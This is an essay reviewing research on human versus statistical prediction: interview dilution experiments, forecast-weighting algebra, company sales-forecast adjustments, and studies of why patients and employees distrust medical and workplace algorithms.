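| Stage | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief description | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| 2. Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| 3. School and college | 28.4% | 46.0% |
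| 4. Army and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

Between the first stage and the last, the readers' confidence rose by almost 20 percentage points, while their accuracy rose by less than two. By the end, they expected to be right about twice as often as they were. They also changed fewer answers as they went on, which suggests they were fitting new facts into an impression they had already formed.

This was only one case, and perhaps nothing in the history could have answered the questions. A fuller file on someone else might have helped. But the readers could not tell that this file hadn't helped them, and their growing confidence would have misled anyone who relied on it.

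A more recent clinical study, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, also found no sign that therapists' more confident predictions were more accurate. The therapists predicted whether patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63% of the time and a statistical model 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it; the combination was right 65% of the time.

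Extra detail can also make predictions worse. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley described the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant facts weaken people's use of relevant ones. Suppose an admissions officer forecasts a GPA of 3.7 for an applicant with excellent marks, then learns that she has two brothers and drives a small car. Neither fact bears on her grades, so the forecast should not change, but people tend to move it toward the average. Nisbett and his colleagues thought this happens because people predict by resemblance, and each ordinary detail makes the applicant look a little less like their idea of an outstanding student.

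An unstructured interview produces many ordinary details. Dana and colleagues point out that the material for the first dilution experiments came from interview snippets, including many remarks that participants considered uninformative.

### The interviews with random answers

In experiments at Carnegie Mellon, Dana and colleagues had students predict one another's grades. They designed the experiments to look for dilution and for what they call *sensemaking*, the tendency to turn almost any set of answers into a coherent story. In the first experiment, 76 students each interviewed one of five fellow students. Twenty-five could ask whatever they liked. Another 25 could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and got honest replies. The remaining 26 had the same restriction, but their interviewees switched to random answers after the midway break.

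Under the secret rule, the answer was "yes" if the first letters of the question's last two words fell in the same half of the alphabet and "no" otherwise. This kept the answers fairly balanced whatever words the interviewer used. For example, if 70% of the words began with a letter from the first half, the chance of a yes was 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Predictions correlated 0.29 with actual grades after the free interviews, 0.20 after the honest restricted ones and 0.42 after the partly random ones. These differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that random answers help, but there was no sign that honest answers helped either. The predictions of interviewers who got random answers followed the student's earlier GPA about as closely (0.54) as those of interviewers who got honest answers under the same restriction (0.53), so the first group had not simply ignored the conversation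 and relied on GPA instead.

Most of the participants also predicted the grades of a student they had not interviewed, and did so more accurately. For every point of difference in students' actual GPAs, their forecasts rose by about half a grade point without an interview but by less than a quarter of a point with one. The interviews made participants distinguish less between stronger and weaker students, which is the effect dilution would have.

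In this comparison, though, participants always made the prediction without an interview last, so they may have learned from their earlier one. That order and the small number of grades they were predicting make the size of the harm uncertain.

In the second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of asking the questions themselves, and in half of the recordings every answer was random. The interviews did no measurable harm this time, mostly because people's predictions were so poor without them. The interviewees' earlier GPA correlated only 0.37 with the grades being predicted, a weaker relationship than in the first experiment, so there was less useful information for an interview to dilute. When the researchers combined the two experiments, predictions were still significantly worse with interviews, but the evidence for harm comes from the first. Neither experiment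 found that interviews improved accuracy.

After watching, participants learned that half of the recorded interviews contained random answers and had to guess which kind they had seen. They recognised 29 of the 32 honest interviews, but also took 19 of the 32 random ones for honest. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but had a much stronger tendency to assume that what they had heard made sense.

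The third experiment makes it less likely that participants used the interviews only because they had just sat through them and felt they were supposed to. In it, 169 other students ranked the methods by how accurate they expected to be with each. Even with the earlier GPA in front of them, 56% ranked having no interview last. The most common ranking was a free interview first, then an honest restricted one, then a random one, then none.

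### Recht's objection: a contest formulas are bound to win

By the 2000s the evidence against clinicians looked overwhelming. Recht argues that this is less surprising than it seems, because the way researchers score these comparisons makes statistical rules more accurate "almost by definition".

His derivation starts with *N* people. Each person *i* has an outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and gets a forecast *p*ᵢ. Before anyone sees the outcomes, the researchers choose a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*) for making forecast *p* when the outcome is *y*. They judge a forecaster by the average penalty:

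average penalty = (1/*N*) × the sum of *S*(*p*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) over all *N* people

Next, Recht assumes that people with the same recorded data, *x*, must get the same forecast, *p*(*x*). Let *n*(*x*) be the number of people with record *x*, and *q*(*x*) the share of them who succeed. Grouping people by their records gives:

average penalty = the sum, over all records *x*, of [*n*(*x*)/*N*] × [*q*(*x*) *S*(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 – *q*(*x*)) *S*(*p*(*x*), 0)]

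Each record's forecast appears in only one term of this sum, so we can find the best forecast for each group separately. Within a group, the penalty depends only on the forecast and the success rate *q*(*x*), so the success rate and the choice of penalty determine the best forecast. Knowing more about the individuals can't improve it, because the rules require the same forecast for everyone with the same record.

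With squared error, the best forecast is the group's success rate, as the earlier case of a single group showed. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no call and 0 for a right one, the best forecast is whichever outcome is more common in the group. The group's rate still determines the best forecast when some mistakes are worse than others. If failing to predict a suicide attempt is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to predict an attempt whenever the group's rate is above 1 in 11. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of measure fixes the best procedure.

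Nobody knows the success rates in advance, but past rates are a good estimate if future cases resemble past ones. Statistical methods are designed to estimate such rates.

In 1996, Grove and Meehl had similarly called the issue theoretically "trivial". They argued that for any set of recorded data there must be a best formula, known only to an imaginary "Omniscient Jones", and that a competent statistician will get closer to it than a clinician will. They thought the comparisons were necessary anyway because so many people refused to believe the result.

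Recht's derivation doesn't apply when the person knows something the formula lacks, as in the broken-leg example and in most of Grove's studies.

If 100 people have identical records and 60 of them succeed, the best single forecast for each is 0.6, with an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If an interviewer can tell which 50 belong to a group in which 80% succeed and which 50 belong to a group in which 40% do, forecasting 0.8 and 0.4 gives an average squared error of (0.16 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.20. The interviewer would then be more accurate than the best possible formula using only the records, even when judged by squared error, the measure that was supposed to guarantee that the formula would do better.

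When accuracy was scored by averages, clinicians with extra information could have beaten the formulas, but they seldom did. Many of the formulas were also far from the best possible, with weights chosen by hand. The results were therefore an empirical finding about people and did not follow by definition.

### What the contests leave out

Recht has a better case about which kinds of question can enter such a contest. Meehl's comparisons need a short list of possible outcomes and data that a formula can use. They can cover whether a patient will return to hospital within a year, but not what is troubling her or what might be worth trying, because nobody has listed the possible answers. Recht notes that Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions like these.

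Grove and Meehl reply that a decision usually involves an implicit forecast. A therapist who chooses one treatment over another must think that it gives the patient a better chance, and that belief can be checked like any other. This argument is persuasive when the options are already known, but it doesn't help anyone think of a new option. In 1996 Grove and Meehl still regarded inventing rich theories as a task for human minds.

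Somebody has to notice a patient's expression or tone of voice before it can go into a formula, and Recht thinks a clinician may be indispensable for this too. Meehl's side can agree, since Grove and Meehl were willing to use clinicians' ratings as inputs. They could add that predictions based on unrecorded observations can still be compared with a formula's. Sarbin's counselors, for example, only had to write down a predicted grade and did not have to explain what they had seen in their interviews.

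Recht also warns that formulas go out of date as the population changes, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they stop working well. Grove and Meehl accept that formulas need regular checks, but point out that a clinician's experience also goes out of date. A clerk who tallies a formula's hits and misses can at least find out when it has stopped working.

Grove and Meehl argue, as in their Russian roulette example, that averages matter when judging a single case. A patient who asks how often a risky operation works would hardly be satisfied if her doctor replied that the percentages don't matter because she is unique. By the same reasoning, a clinician who claims to see what a formula misses should be judged by how often such claims prove right. A fair test would need to record what the clinician knew that the formula lacked, but hardly any of the 136 studies were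 designed to measure how much those facts helped.

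## 1988–2009: Experiments and company records on facts missing from the model

Companies that sell goods to the public forecast their sales every week or month, and many let staff change the computer's forecast. Some keep both numbers, which can soon be compared with actual sales. These records come close to the log of confident overrides that Meehl wanted clinicians to keep. They also contain the best early evidence for the human uniqueness belief, because staff sometimes knew about events, such as a coming promotion, that were missing from the software's data.

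### Rare facts in applicants' files

In 1988 the psychologist Eric Johnson published research on physicians who judged applicants for medical residencies, the hospital posts in which junior doctors train. The physicians used rare cues, meaning details found in few applicants' files. A model based on grades and test scores would leave out such details, so the physicians were at least considering the kind of information that could improve on its predictions.

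Johnson and Colin Camerer later reviewed research on expert prediction, and Hambrick (1998) summarises their explanation of why experts predict badly. An equation weighs the same facts in every case, but an expert picks out a few that seem telling in a particular case, and those facts may have little to do with the outcome. Experts also like rules in which one fact changes the meaning of another. Six facts can form 15 pairs, so an expert who looks for a telling combination will usually find one that seems to matter.

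In one of the review's examples, a woman hallucinated a raven beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist concluded that she imagined dying or leaving her husband, like Lenore in the poem. The raven is too rare for any formula to include, but it helps predict what she will do only if the psychologist's reading of the poem also applies to her. That makes it much weaker evidence than a hip cast.

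In some fields, picking out a few facts takes skill. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, an accurate list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Hospital residents did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not they also saw the photograph.

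The irrelevant items on the list probably distracted the experienced doctors. If the list left out something only a trained eye could see, that could explain why they did badly with the list alone, but not why reading it first hurt them when they went on to see the whole photograph.

Larrick and Feiler argue that this kind of skill develops only where the task is predictable and feedback is quick and accurate. Physicians who choose residents wait a long time to learn how their choices turned out.

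### Averaging the manager and the model

Business forecasters get faster feedback and have a better record. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. In all five, a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone.

Blattberg and Hoch found that combining the model's forecasts with the managers' raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a set of forecasts accounts for, by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two alone. That is a 16% improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They measured R² on cases they had not used to fit the combination. They also assessed a rule of thumb that needs no fitting, "50% model + 50% manager".

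The average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either one, even when neither contains any private information. If the model forecasts sales of 110, the manager forecasts 80 and the company sells 100, they miss by 10 and 20, but their average of 95 misses by 5. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* (1986) reports this kind of gain for 68 monthly series, even though the forecasters worked in a laboratory and presumably knew little about the series beyond their past values. Plain averaging also worked far better than letting people combine the forecasts by judgment.

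To isolate the managers' intuition, Blattberg and Hoch looked at the part of each manager's forecast that the model's inputs could not explain. Their models were simple, though, so some of that part may have come from managers making better use of the same recorded facts, rather than from context missing from the model.

Economists got similar results at about the same time. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares the forecasts of three unadjusted models with those of four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models' output. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate, with important exceptions. Because the four forecasters may have had better models, the article also compares adjusted forecasts with the unadjusted output of the same models. Adjustment improved accuracy more often than not.

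### How much weight a hunch deserves

These results look very different from the clinical ones. To explain the difference, *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* (Yaniv and Hogarth, 1993) proposed that whether people or models predict better depends on how much context there is and whether both have it. A little algebra shows why this matters and why having context is not enough.

Suppose a bakery uses a model to forecast how many boxes of bread it will sell each Saturday. Local events missing from the model, such as a street fair or a closed road, push sales up or down with a variance of 4. Chance adds a variance of 5. If the two are unrelated, the model's mean squared error is 4 + 5 = 9.

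The manager hears about these events and estimates their effect, but imperfectly. Some of the gossip is wrong, and she may misjudge how many people a fair will bring in. Her reading is the true effect plus noise, and she adds some fraction *w* of it to the model's forecast:

forecast = model's forecast + *w* × manager's reading

If *C* is the variance of the context, *N* the variance of the noise in her reading and *E* the variance of chance, and these are all unrelated, then:

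mean squared error = (1 – *w*)² × *C* + *w*² × *N* + *E*

The first term is the context she leaves out by not adjusting fully, and the second is the noise she lets in by adjusting. A larger weight reduces one and increases the other:

| Noise variance | Weight on her reading | Context left out | Noise let in | Chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
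| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 5 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 17 |

With noise of 4, she should move the forecast half as far as her reading suggests. If she thinks a fair will raise sales by four boxes, she should add two. That cuts the error from 9 to 7, but if she adds all four, she is no more accurate than the model. With noise of 12, the lowest error she can reach is 8, and moving the forecast as far as her reading suggests nearly doubles the model's error.

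Setting the slope of the error with respect to *w* to zero gives the general result:

best weight = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

lowest error = *E* + *C* × *N* / (*C* + *N*)

At the best weight, the gain over the model is *C*² / (*C* + *N*). A person beats the model if she gives her reading any weight above zero and below twice the best one. But if she trusts her reading completely, she beats the model only when the context varies more than the noise in her reading.

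Even with noise of 12, the manager's reading correlates at 0.33 with the part of sales that the model misses. Like the person who was right in 40 of 100 overrides, she has real information but does harm by trusting it too much.

Yaniv and Hogarth's point about shared context also follows. If the bakery could record the exact effect of each event and add it to the model, the model's error would fall to 5, lower than the manager can achieve with a noisy reading. If nothing relevant is happening locally, *C* is zero, so the best weight is also zero and her adjustments only add error.

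The formula also shows why an equal-weight average is a reasonable choice for a company that doesn't know how good its managers' information is. If the manager's own forecast gives her reading full weight, averaging it with the model's forecast gives the reading a weight of 0.5. The average is more accurate than the model alone whenever the best weight is above 0.25, and more accurate than her unaided forecast whenever the best weight is below 0.75.

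All this assumes that her readings are right on average. If they run two boxes too high, then with noise of 4 and a weight of 0.5, the error is 8 instead of 7. She could fix this by subtracting two boxes from every reading, but she would only know about the bias if someone kept records.

### Four companies' sales forecasts

The largest set of such records is in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006). They collected 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products. Makers of pharmaceuticals, food and household goods supplied monthly forecasts, and a retailer supplied weekly ones. For each forecast, they had the software's figure, the final figure and the actual sales.

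The software mostly extrapolated from past sales. Staff from marketing, sales, production and other departments then met to review its figures using information such as promotional plans, weather forecasts and news about customers. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, depending on the company. The retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in the other.

In the published version, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, report that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. This is much better than the clinicians' record, but the average conceals a large difference between raising a forecast and lowering it. The errors below, from the working paper, are percentages of actual sales, with the most extreme cases left out of the means:

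| Adjustments | Number | Right direction | Median error, before and after | Mean error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 66% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 72% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 49% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 80% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

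Downward adjustments improved forecasts everywhere. The manufacturers' upward adjustments slightly improved the typical forecast but increased the mean error, because a few were badly wrong. Those few caused the kind of large error that human judgment is usually said to prevent.

Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A forecast can be too high by any percentage of actual sales but too low by at most 100%, so the measure penalizes raising forecasts more than lowering them. That doesn't explain why the retailer's staff were right about the direction only half the time when they raised forecasts.

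Fildes and colleagues also estimated what weight each kind of adjustment deserved. The question differs slightly from the bakery's, because the staff had already decided how far to move. A weight of 1 means that their adjustments were about the right size on average, and a weight of 0.5 means that they should have moved half as far. The second column of figures gives the weights when the equation also includes the latest sales and the latest forecast error:

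| Adjustments | Best weight | Best weight with recent results included |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Retailer, upward | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Retailer, downward | 0.62 | 0.37 |

None of the weights is zero, so all four kinds of adjustment contained some information about sales. When the news was bad, the manufacturers' staff adjusted their forecasts by almost exactly the right amount. When it was good, they adjusted them by about twice as much as they should have, and the retailer's staff by nearly four times as much as they should have.

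Cutting the upward adjustments in half, as an equal-weight average would, reduced the mean error in later forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1% for the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% for the retailer. The software's unadjusted forecasts had even lower errors, 32.3% and 30.3% respectively. Halving the downward adjustments made the forecasts worse.

Using fitted weights instead reduced the retailer's error on upward adjustments to 27.4%, slightly better than the software alone. Part of that gain probably came from the equation scaling down the software's forecasts, which tended to be too high, rather than from what the staff knew. For the manufacturers, the fitted weights gave a mean error of 32.9%, no better than the software, although the median error was two percentage points lower.

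### Private information or a poor model?

When the equation included recent sales, the weight on the retailer's downward adjustments fell from 0.62 to 0.37, as the second column of weights shows. Those sales were already in the companies' records, and a better formula would have made more use of them. Some of what looked like inside knowledge was probably just staff noticing that sales had dropped and that the software was slow to react.

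A cruder comparison also suggests that the retailer's software was easy to improve on. For the products whose forecasts the staff lowered, predicting that each week's sales would equal the previous week's would have given a mean error of 24.5%, compared with 28.5% for the adjusted forecasts and 40.9% for the software.

The manufacturers' downward adjustments pass this test. Repeating the previous month's sales would have given a mean error of 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for the staff's forecasts. The adjustments also still had a weight of 0.80 when recent results were included in the equation. I'd be surprised if a slightly better extrapolation could have closed that gap. These results are the best evidence from this period that people in ordinary jobs had useful private information and used it well.

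The retailer's upward adjustments may also deserve some leniency, because Fildes and colleagues found that in many weeks its staff were confusing a forecast of demand with a decision about how much to stock. A shop that wants to avoid empty shelves may sensibly order more than it expects to sell. That number is a bad prediction of demand, but the person who wrote it down may not have expected to sell that much. The pharmaceutical company also preferred to forecast high.

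### Which adjustments helped

Larger adjustments tended to be better. Fildes and colleagues split each kind of adjustment at its median size and counted how often staff had moved the forecast in the right direction. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the figure was 55% for the smaller half and 74% for the larger. For the retailer's, it was 36% and 61%, so the smaller half did worse than chance. For downward adjustments, the figures ranged from 63% to 82%.

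The researchers think people make large changes when they have solid information and small ones when they are hedging. This fits Meehl's advice to override a formula only when the case is about as clear as a broken leg. But a large adjustment can still be the wrong size. If the software forecasts 100, the staff raise that to 125 and the company sells 110, the staff have chosen the right direction but increased the error from 10 to 15.

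Banning small adjustments would not have made the forecasts more accurate. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smallest half of adjustments in later data, the mean error for lowered forecasts rose from 29.8% to 36.0% at the manufacturers and from 23.6% to 27.0% at the retailer. Many of those small reductions had been in the right direction but not large enough. For raised forecasts, the ban made little difference or slightly increased the error, because the most harmful adjustments were the large ones.

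The kind of information also mattered. Except at the pharmaceutical company, forecasters named promotions as their main reason for adjusting, and they also mentioned price changes, weather and stock levels. Like a broken leg, a promotion is a definite event that everyone in the meeting can confirm, and the direction of its effect is rarely in doubt. The size of the effect is much less certain, so forecasters can easily overestimate it.

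Laboratory studies that Fildes and colleagues review fit this pattern. Adjustments for a known event that the statistical forecast leaves out tend to help, provided the information is reliable and random variation doesn't obscure the event's effect. But people also adjust when they have no extra information, apparently because they see patterns in random movements. In one experiment, participants kept adjusting while a display showed that their adjustments were making their forecasts worse and costing them money.

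The companies' staff had less feedback than that. Their software gave them no reliable way to see whether past adjustments had helped, and nobody reviewed those that went in the wrong direction. Good predictions that came true a month late do not fully explain these errors. Among the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments made after a wrong-way one were also in the wrong direction, about the same as the overall rate of 32%.

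A company could use its staff's knowledge but let a formula weigh it. Dana and Thomas (2006) argue for this approach in clinical work in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*. They accept that clinicians supply information that frequency tables can't capture, but think a mechanical rule should make the final decision. In one of their studies, models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical regressions. In the other, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgments.

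Much of the knowledge missing from sales forecasting models would have been easy to record. A company knows the dates of its own promotions and what it sold during earlier ones. Three of the four forecasting systems had a place for notes on why staff had changed a figure, but staff used it so haphazardly that they could not use the notes to explain their past adjustments. They also had no file of similar promotions to consult, and Fildes and colleagues observed that "each event is instead treated as unique."

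## 2008–2022: Why people think machines overlook what is unique

The sales staff had some reason to think they knew things the software didn't. Many interviewers and clinicians thought the same, with much less reason. From 2008 onwards, psychologists and marketing researchers proposed several explanations for the belief that human judgment captures context machines miss. Most of their experiments studied people affected by a decision, such as patients and employees.

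### Faith in experience

Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, tried to explain why employers kept trusting informal interviews when written tests predicted job performance better. He blamed the belief that a good enough assessor could predict job performance almost perfectly, and the belief that people get better at predicting behaviour by intuition as they gain experience.

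Ignorance of the research didn't seem to be the problem. One of Highhouse's students surveyed 206 human resources professionals, who agreed by more than three to one that tests are effective for evaluating candidates. They agreed by a similar margin that you can learn more from an informal chat, and that you can "read between the lines" to see who is suitable. Highhouse compares them to people who know that a store-brand cold remedy has the same ingredients as the famous brand but don't trust it for their own colds.

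In an earlier study, he and two colleagues had asked retail managers to judge hypothetical applicants. The managers gave extraversion more weight than mental ability when they learned about extraversion from an unstructured interview and about mental ability from a written test. When the researchers swapped the two sources, the managers gave mental ability more weight, apparently because they trusted whatever came out of the interview.

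People who believe that success at work can be predicted almost perfectly will think even a good test performs badly. A trade magazine for executives had claimed that technical competence accounts for only 20% of success in many top jobs and psychological factors for the rest. Highhouse, as an illustration, instead attributes 10% to psychological factors and 70% to things nobody can predict before the person starts work. Someone who expects to explain everything will see a test that leaves 75% of the variation unexplained as incomplete, and may look to an experienced interviewer to fill the gap. In the bakery example, this would mean mistaking chance for context and so overestimating how much the manager's reading could add.

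People seem to underrate chance. Robert Abelson found in 1985 that knowledgeable baseball fans overestimated by a factor of 75 how much skill, rather than luck, contributes to whether a player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. When a consultant reported a correlation of 0.50 between a test and job performance, a senior manager saw no reason for enthusiasm, although that correlation is very good for this kind of work.

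*Why don't they learn*, a commentary on Highhouse's article, suggests that managers rarely see how rejected candidates later perform, so they probably assume each rejection was right and count it as another success.

Highhouse also considers whether experts might improve predictions by spotting broken legs. He cites a 1971 study in which Robyn Dawes examined the decisions of a four-person graduate admissions committee. The committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with students' later performance, while the predictions of an equation imitating the committee correlated 0.25, much as Goldberg had found with clinicians. The part of the judgments that the equation didn't reproduce, which would include the effect of any special facts the members had noticed, correlated only 0.01 with performance.

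This is decent evidence that the committee's departures from its own habits were useless on the whole, but it doesn't explain why people trust committees. Highhouse inferred the two beliefs from other people's research without measuring either, so nobody knew whether the managers who held them most strongly were the ones who rejected tests. He accepts that habit, office politics and the law also play a part.

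### Uniqueness neglect

Patients have no professional pride to protect, so they might prefer a person for different reasons than professionals do. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed that patients do so because of *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that a machine will ignore what is distinctive about one's own case.

The first four sets of studies established that people preferred human providers to machines. Participants were less likely to use a health service from a machine than from a comparable human (study 1), and would pay more to switch from a machine to a human than the reverse (study 2). In studies 3A to 3C, participants compared two providers whose performance they knew, for skin cancer screening, emergency triage and a pacemaker operation. A provider's better record influenced their preference less when that provider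 was a machine. In study 4, participants chose among providers that varied in type, accuracy and price, and they preferred the human with accuracy and price held constant.

The remaining studies tested explanations for this resistance. In study 5, it was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. Study 6 used a mediation analysis to check whether participants offered a machine worried more about being overlooked, and whether that worry statistically accounted for their reluctance. The results supported both, but this kind of test is easy to overrate because researchers can randomly assign who is offered a machine but not who worries. Someone who dislikes medical machines because of privacy may also agree, when asked, that a machine would miss something about them. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* links patients' reluctance to worries about both privacy and whether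 treatment would fit their condition.

Studies 7 to 9 are more convincing because the researchers changed the situation and the resistance went away. It went away when they described the machine's care as personalised (study 7), when participants chose for somebody else (study 8), and when the machine only supported a human doctor's decision (study 9).

In Study 8, people objected to machine care for themselves but not for others, which suggests that they didn't simply think machines made worse diagnoses. Boston University's *Comprehending Why Medical AI Is Perceived As A Concern Amongst The Public*, a summary of a talk by Longoni, attributes this to people seeing machine care as standardised, which they think is fine for others but not for them.

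Patients who consider themselves exceptions can't all be right. If a system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and most of those patients consider themselves exceptions, then the 90% is mostly a success rate among people who consider themselves exceptions. A particular patient may still be a real exception, for example because they have a rare condition that is missing from the system's data, but feeling unique isn't evidence of that.

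The other two results have held up less clearly. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* describes a US survey experiment in which 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor over a clinic that used AI. Promising that the clinic would listen to the patient's lifestyle, values and goals in a 45-minute interview multiplied the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 1.27, which would raise a 45% share to about 51%. That fits study 7, but the clinic's staff would do the listening, so respondents may have liked the human attention without thinking better of the machine.

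*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that experiments with written scenarios conflict on how patients view doctors whom machines only assist. In some, as in study 9, patients accepted an assisted doctor as readily as one working alone. In others, learning about the AI made the doctor seem less competent, empathetic or trustworthy. Highhouse describes a similar result from 2007, when people rated doctors who diagnosed ankle injuries with a computer's help as less competent and thorough than doctors who used no aid.

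### When the machine is known to be better

In most of these studies, the machine and the human were equally accurate. In studies 3A to 3C they sometimes weren't, and Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, noticed what participants chose when the machine had the better record. Participants had answered on a seven-point scale on which 4 meant no preference and anything higher meant that they favoured the second provider, in these cases the machine. The figures in brackets are lower 95% confidence limits, which Pezzo and Beckstead worked out on the assumption that all the groups were the same size:

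| Service | Machine slightly better | Machine much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker operation | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

All six averages and their lower limits are above 4, so people preferred the machine when they knew it did better. Longoni and her co-authors had instead compared these ratings with those of participants choosing between two humans. Participants preferred a better human to a worse human more strongly than they preferred a better machine to a worse human, so the same data could also show resistance to machines. By a standard measure of effect size, differences in performance mattered two to three times as much as whether the better provider was a human or a machine.

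Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always prefer a human. They had meant that a human provider is one attraction among several, which a large enough advantage in accuracy or price can outweigh. In their earlier Study 4, having a robot instead of a human had an average utility of –29.78, and accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 87%, had a utility of 26.54. They interpreted the results as showing that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second and price a distant third.

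Participants varied widely, though. The average of –29.78 had a standard deviation of 52.23. If individual values followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the robot at the same price and accuracy.

The two sides hardly disagreed about the data, but Pezzo and Beckstead had a fair complaint about the wording. The 2019 paper said that participants resisted machines even when told that the machines performed better. *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don’t Patients Trust It?*, which the researchers wrote for a general audience in Harvard Business Review, likewise calls patients reluctant to use medical AI "even when it outperforms human doctors". In a second reply, *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead reported that none of the more than 25 articles citing the study had mentioned that people chose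 the better machine, and that two had cited it as evidence of the opposite.

The US survey experiment also found that telling respondents that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialist doctors multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, enough to raise a share of 45% to about 55%. This had a larger effect than the promise to listen, though many people still chose the doctor.

Pezzo and Beckstead's second reply also raises a puzzle about uniqueness neglect. Someone who believed that the machine's experience didn't apply to them should ignore its success rate, because that rate comes from other people. Most participants didn't ignore it. For them, uniqueness neglect seems to have been a modest drawback. People who feel most unique might react differently, but study 5, which measured how unique people felt, only offered them equally accurate providers, so it couldn't test this.

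### Reduced to a number

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, looked at employees whose promotion, pay or job depends on somebody's assessment. They proposed that people see algorithms as *reductionistic*. In this view, an algorithm first turns a person's qualities into numbers, losing or ignoring whatever doesn't fit. It then can't account for how the facts bear on one another, because some important ones are missing.

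In their first study, 199 working adults read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. They rated the process as fairer when managers decided whom to promote or lay off (4.92 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when an algorithm did (4.21). They thought managers and the algorithm took things like hours worked and client billing into account about equally, but that managers took more account of leadership, attitude and potential (5.43 versus 4.53).

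Participants also estimated that the algorithm used more factors in the decision than the managers did, 7.5 on average compared with 6.0. Their complaint was therefore that it used the wrong kind of information, rather than too little. This view is close to the claim that the facts that matter most can't be recorded on a form.

The fourth study tested this more directly by giving the human and the machine the same material. In the scenario, sales staff recorded a video explaining their year and putting their figures in context. Either a manager or an algorithm trained to assess such videos then reviewed everything. The 197 students who read the scenario still considered the algorithm less fair than the manager (3.87 against 4.35) and less able to put the facts in context. If they believed the description, they accepted that the algorithm had the context but doubted that it could use it.

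In a fifth study, with more realistic stakes, Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they were about to record a video interview and that the best performers would be shortlisted for future job opportunities. They also told half the students what the evaluator would look for, such as insightful ideas, vocabulary and tone of voice. These details made a human evaluator seem fairer, but not an algorithm. Students who didn't get the details saw little difference in fairness between the two.

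The largest study gives a sense of how much this belief matters outside a laboratory. In it, 1,654 employees of a private university read about a possible new way of deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. Those who read about a human resources team rated its fairness at 3.52 on average, while those who read about an algorithm gave it 3.35. The gap is so small that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about the human team would give the higher rating about 53% of the time.

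The criteria a process used affected its fairness ratings more than whether people or an algorithm ran it. Employees rated a process 3.58 for fairness when it considered leadership, attitudes and potential, and 3.30 when it considered profitability, hours and completed projects. They rated a team of people working from a spreadsheet as less fair, just as they did an algorithm. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be a dislike of being judged by numbers.

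Human involvement helped only when the human made the decision. In a study about bonuses, people still regarded the process as the algorithm's when staff could adjust its decisions by up to 10%. When a human team made the decision and could consult an algorithm, people rated the process much like a purely human one. This agrees with Longoni's ninth study, in which the doctor made the decision.

### Accuracy and fair treatment

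These ratings don't show whether participants thought the algorithm would predict worse. Newman and colleagues argue that people consider a process fair partly because it uses accurate information, so people who doubt that an algorithm accounts for context also doubt that it is fair. This is plausible, but people can also think a process is unfair for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

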